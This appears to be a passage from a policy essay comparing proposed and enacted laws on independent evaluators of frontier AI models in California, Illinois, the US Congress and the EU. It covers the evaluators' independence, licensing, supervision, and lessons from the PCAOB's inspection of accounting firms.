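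This division would require much larger institutes. Stein and colleagues suggest that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff. A government that hired 200 specialists quickly could easily leave the nonprofits it also relied on without enough staff.

A government can also write a test without running it, or pay someone else to write it. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) distinguish tests developed by governments, by governments with contractors, by grant-funded third parties and by AI companies, and propose nine criteria for choosing who should develop each test. Mixing these arrangements could reduce shared mistakes. For example, a public laboratory might run tests from three unrelated groups, because a single official test would give every evaluator the same blind spot.

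### California's label and register

The second design leaves evaluation to private organisations, and the American laws differ on whether developers must use them. California passed two of these laws in September 2026. Under the one reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs that can show expertise in assessing AI risks, but no developer has to hire one. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, so the first designations may come after that date.

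Under these criteria, an IVO should have no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses and should reach its conclusions free from that company's control. It may charge the company market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. It must manage conflicts of interest, including financial ones, but the law doesn't limit how much of its income may come from one client. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of conflicts that impair independence and conduct that gives reasonable grounds to question an IVO's objectivity. The second of these is close to the accountants' test of appearance.

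A developer might volunteer for an assessment because it could help in court. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, offers a similar incentive. Kalkar and colleagues describe it as a voluntary pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Companies that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The department would presumably also be responsible for withdrawing an IVO's approval.

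From 2029, California's other law will require anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit to register, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders from the register and refer them to the attorney general. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks a company's internal controls for compliance with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, an evaluator who only measured a model's hacking skill might not need to register.

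AB 1405 bars an auditor from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the company while she is taking part in the audit. She also may not do the audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair her independence. Earlier versions also barred her from auditing a company that had employed her in the previous 12 months and from joining it within 12 months afterwards. The legislature replaced both bans with the general test of independence. This keeps more former developer staff available as auditors, which matters in such a small field, but it also lets an auditor apply for a job at the company within days of finishing her report.

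Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from AB 1405's independence standards because their profession's rules already bind them. Those rules are strict about money and employment, but they were not written with AI evaluations in mind.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and in Congress

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of the largest developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million to commission an audit every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit and describe their conflicts of interest, which is more than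 most published evaluations have done.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest". A shareholding would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic or $400,000 worth of free model use would. California's wording includes business relationships, so it would probably cover Accenture more easily.

The audit provisions also don't make any public body responsible for approving or disqualifying auditors. The developer picks its own auditor, who must have "demonstrated competence", but nobody is responsible for checking this beforehand. State officials who ask for the auditor's report receive it with any redactions the developer is allowed to make, so they may be unable to judge the auditor's work afterwards either.

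The auditor has a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. But the audit covers compliance with the law, which mainly requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on its models. Since the developer chooses its own risk thresholds, an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had fully followed a weak framework.

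The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Kalkar and colleagues call the FRONTIER AI Act, goes further and has two tiers. Large developers would commission an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the IVO's role as an ongoing assessment, with access to unredacted records at any time. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

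A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the whole AI industry, whereas the Illinois rule covers only ties to the developer under audit. Accenture and Goodfire would probably struggle to meet this test. METR might pass, despite its free use of developers' models. Much would depend on the Under Secretary's rules about IVOs' staff. A ban on anyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude many qualified people.

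The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, departed seriously from its approved plan or used obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This rule gives an IVO a strong reason not to suppress findings. It also gives an IVO a reason to recommend every precaution it can think of, so that it can later show that it had recommended the right one.

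The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings benefits of $5 billion a year and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of that disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected annual loss is $100 million and the model passes easily. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. An evaluator could not determine with any current test which probability is closer to the truth, so her decision would rest heavily on her prior beliefs about AI, which evaluators and developers' safety staff tend to share.

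The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026. Under the draft, CAISI's director would license and oversee the IVOs that large developers had to retain, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISI would also do evaluations of its own. The draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. That would address the embedded evaluators' fear of retaliation, but people harmed by a model could not sue an IVO that had merely been careless.

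The FRONTIER Act went to committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk audit requirements on developers, so if Congress passes it before 2028, Illinois's first audit may never take place. Chip Roy, a conservative congressman, called federal preemption a "non-starter" when the earlier draft appeared.

### Europe's code and the White House accord

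The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

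With so few evaluators, many developers could use the second exception. A developer might advertise for an evaluator, insist on terms that no independent organisation would accept, and then report that nobody suitable had applied. The first exception depends on comparing a new model's safety with an old one's, and the developer makes that comparison first. The AI Office can question either claim, so it has good reason to keep its own list of evaluators who were available.

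Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but no regulator oversees it. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Kalkar and colleagues object that it endorses a system in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators. The accord's advantage is speed, since the signatories could appoint auditors immediately, while Illinois requires nothing until 2028.

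| Measure | Must developers use an evaluator? | Main independence test | Who approves evaluators? | Who can withdraw approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | No control by, or operational dependence on, the company; pay not tied to results | Government Operations Agency | The same agency |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | No relationship likely to impair independence; no job talks during the audit | Government Operations Agency, through registration | The same agency |
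| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No financial interest either way; pay not tied to results | No public body | No public body |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Yes, yearly | No financial interest either way | No public body | No public body |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Yes, continuously | Independence from the AI industry | Under Secretary for AI Security | The Under Secretary, who must do so on listed grounds |
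| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Independent and adequately qualified | No public body | No public body |
| White House Accord | By voluntary promise | An independent external auditor or evaluator | No public body | No public body |

Illinois has enacted the strictest audit requirement, due to start in 2028, but does not vet the auditors. California plans to vet auditors carefully but does not require anyone to hire one. Of the measures in the table, only the upper tier of the federal bill requires both the use of an evaluator and a licence for that evaluator.

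### Who would supervise the evaluators?

A licence gives little assurance unless someone checks the licensed evaluator's work. Kalkar and colleagues propose a body that would designate and oversee IVOs but do no evaluations itself, because if it did, it would be judging its competitors and perhaps its own methods. They suggest that the body could be outside government, like ABET, a nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees in the United States, and that this might help it avoid political pressure and civil service pay limits.

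An IVO would qualify for a particular kind of work, so approval to assess AI tutors in schools would not cover testing hacking skills. At first, the approving body would check only what it can already verify, such as expertise and quality control. It would add approved methods to the requirements once researchers had validated them.

Individual evaluators would take proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use. Where possible, testers would mix simulated cases into ordinary work so that evaluators would not know when they were being tested. Testers could fairly easily add doctored logs to a genuine batch, but would struggle to present a fake model as real in a developer's offices. Short tests can identify only the clearly incompetent, because an evaluator who finds eight of ten planted faults could have a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

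The body would also inspect finished evaluations, choosing some at random, some because a mistake would have serious consequences, and some because of credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections, or declare it materially deficient. An IVO whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new assignments and put its designation under review.

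Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputes over access to an arbitrator whose decisions bind both sides. Suppose the imaginary researcher asks her old employer for all 400,000 of its logs. The company could object, but would have to offer an alternative, such as 3,000 logs chosen at random. The arbitrator might accept that sample if the researcher could also run her own searches on the rest. Europe's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from large online platforms. Arbitration would have to be fast, since leading developers release a new model about every two months.

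A body that does no evaluations may not attract people who are good at them. Its inspectors would need to recognise a badly designed test, and most people who can do that already work for evaluators or developers. The body might borrow staff from a public laboratory such as UK AISI, as long as they did not inspect work they had helped with.

### What inspectors find when they check auditors

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron collapsed, has inspected audit firms for two decades. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. In 2023 its staff found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits inspected. That share fell to 39 per cent in 2024, and from 26 to 20 per cent at the four largest US firms.

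A company's accounts may be right even if the audit was deficient. The inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, these auditors had detailed standards, professional exams and long experience, and they knew that inspectors might come. AI evaluators have much less of this, so a similar inspection of their work would very likely find many unsupported conclusions.

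Inspection also seems to improve auditors' work. Some countries have refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, even those that audit companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Other differences between the countries could explain this result, but it fits the evidence from Gujarat that auditors report more truthfully when someone may repeat their work.

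The PCAOB has struggled to stay independent. KPMG hired several of its staff and used them to obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, then went back over the paperwork for some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI supervisor that drew on the same few specialists as the IVOs would face the same risk. Being a nonprofit did not protect the PCAOB from political pressure either. Its chair resigned in July 2025 at the request of the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The House of Representatives had voted that year to abolish the board, but the Senate dropped the plan.

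A supervisor of AI evaluators could inspect every major evaluation of the most advanced models, because so few companies train them. The PCAOB inspects only a sample of audits.

### Rules written before the methods exist

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, its representative argued that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, so a register would encourage work of uneven quality and create distrust. The objection has merit. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there are none for deciding whether a company manages the risk of losing control of its models. Officials who have to approve something may settle for a checklist, and evaluators may then stop looking for anything that isn't on it.

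The usual reply is that a law can settle some questions now and leave others for later. Legislators already know enough to ban fees that depend on results, guarantee access and require disclosure of job negotiations. Kalkar and colleagues would leave methods for later and, in the meantime, require IVOs to admit when no reliable method exists for a question. On this point SB 813 looks wiser than the FRONTIER Act, which would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules and then require a finding that each applicant's methods are adequate. For some of the risks in the bill, the Under Secretary might be unable to honestly make that finding for any applicant.

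Waiting is also risky, because developers already decide what outsiders test and how, and their habits will become the accepted practice unless someone else sets one.

### Do developers write the rules?

Developers may shape the official rules as well. SB 813 requires the agency to set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues cite press reports that Anthropic has offered Congress its own draft bill. Under that draft, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Would-be evaluators also have an interest in the rules, since new requirements bring them work.

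Excluding the engineers would leave officials writing rules for systems they had never used. SB 813 also puts AI safety experts in the working groups and makes the agency report the groups' findings to the legislature, where others can challenge them. Competitors don't always want the same rule, because a company with strong safeguards may welcome a standard that its rival would fail. But they share an interest in narrow access and generous redactions, so the agency should trust their advice least on those subjects. In a related case, Kalkar and colleagues sensibly would let companies give technical advice on evaluation contracts but not vote on who wins them.

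### Is catastrophic risk too narrow a target?

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that caused a thousand separate losses of $2 million each would do $2 billion in damage without meeting the definition. The definition also wouldn't cover a hiring tool that unfairly rejected 100,000 applicants. Kalkar and colleagues argue that focusing on catastrophic risk adopts the developers' own agenda and neglects harms that are already common. Under their approach, a model might need an IVO's assessment when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

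Supporters of the narrower laws can answer that ordinary harms already have other remedies. A rejected applicant can sue for discrimination, and a business can stop using a product that loses it money, but suing is little use after a disaster that bankrupts the developer. The FRONTIER Act would also still let states protect children, apply their general laws and regulate how people use AI. And the field's few dozen specialists in dangerous capabilities can't examine every chatbot used in schools.

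Those specialists wouldn't have to, because testing a school's AI tutor mainly requires people who understand teaching and children. Kalkar and colleagues propose designating evaluators by type of work, which would let the two kinds of evaluation grow separately. It would also bring in evaluators who had never worked for a developer or hoped to, and some of them might later learn enough to question how the specialists test for catastrophic risks.
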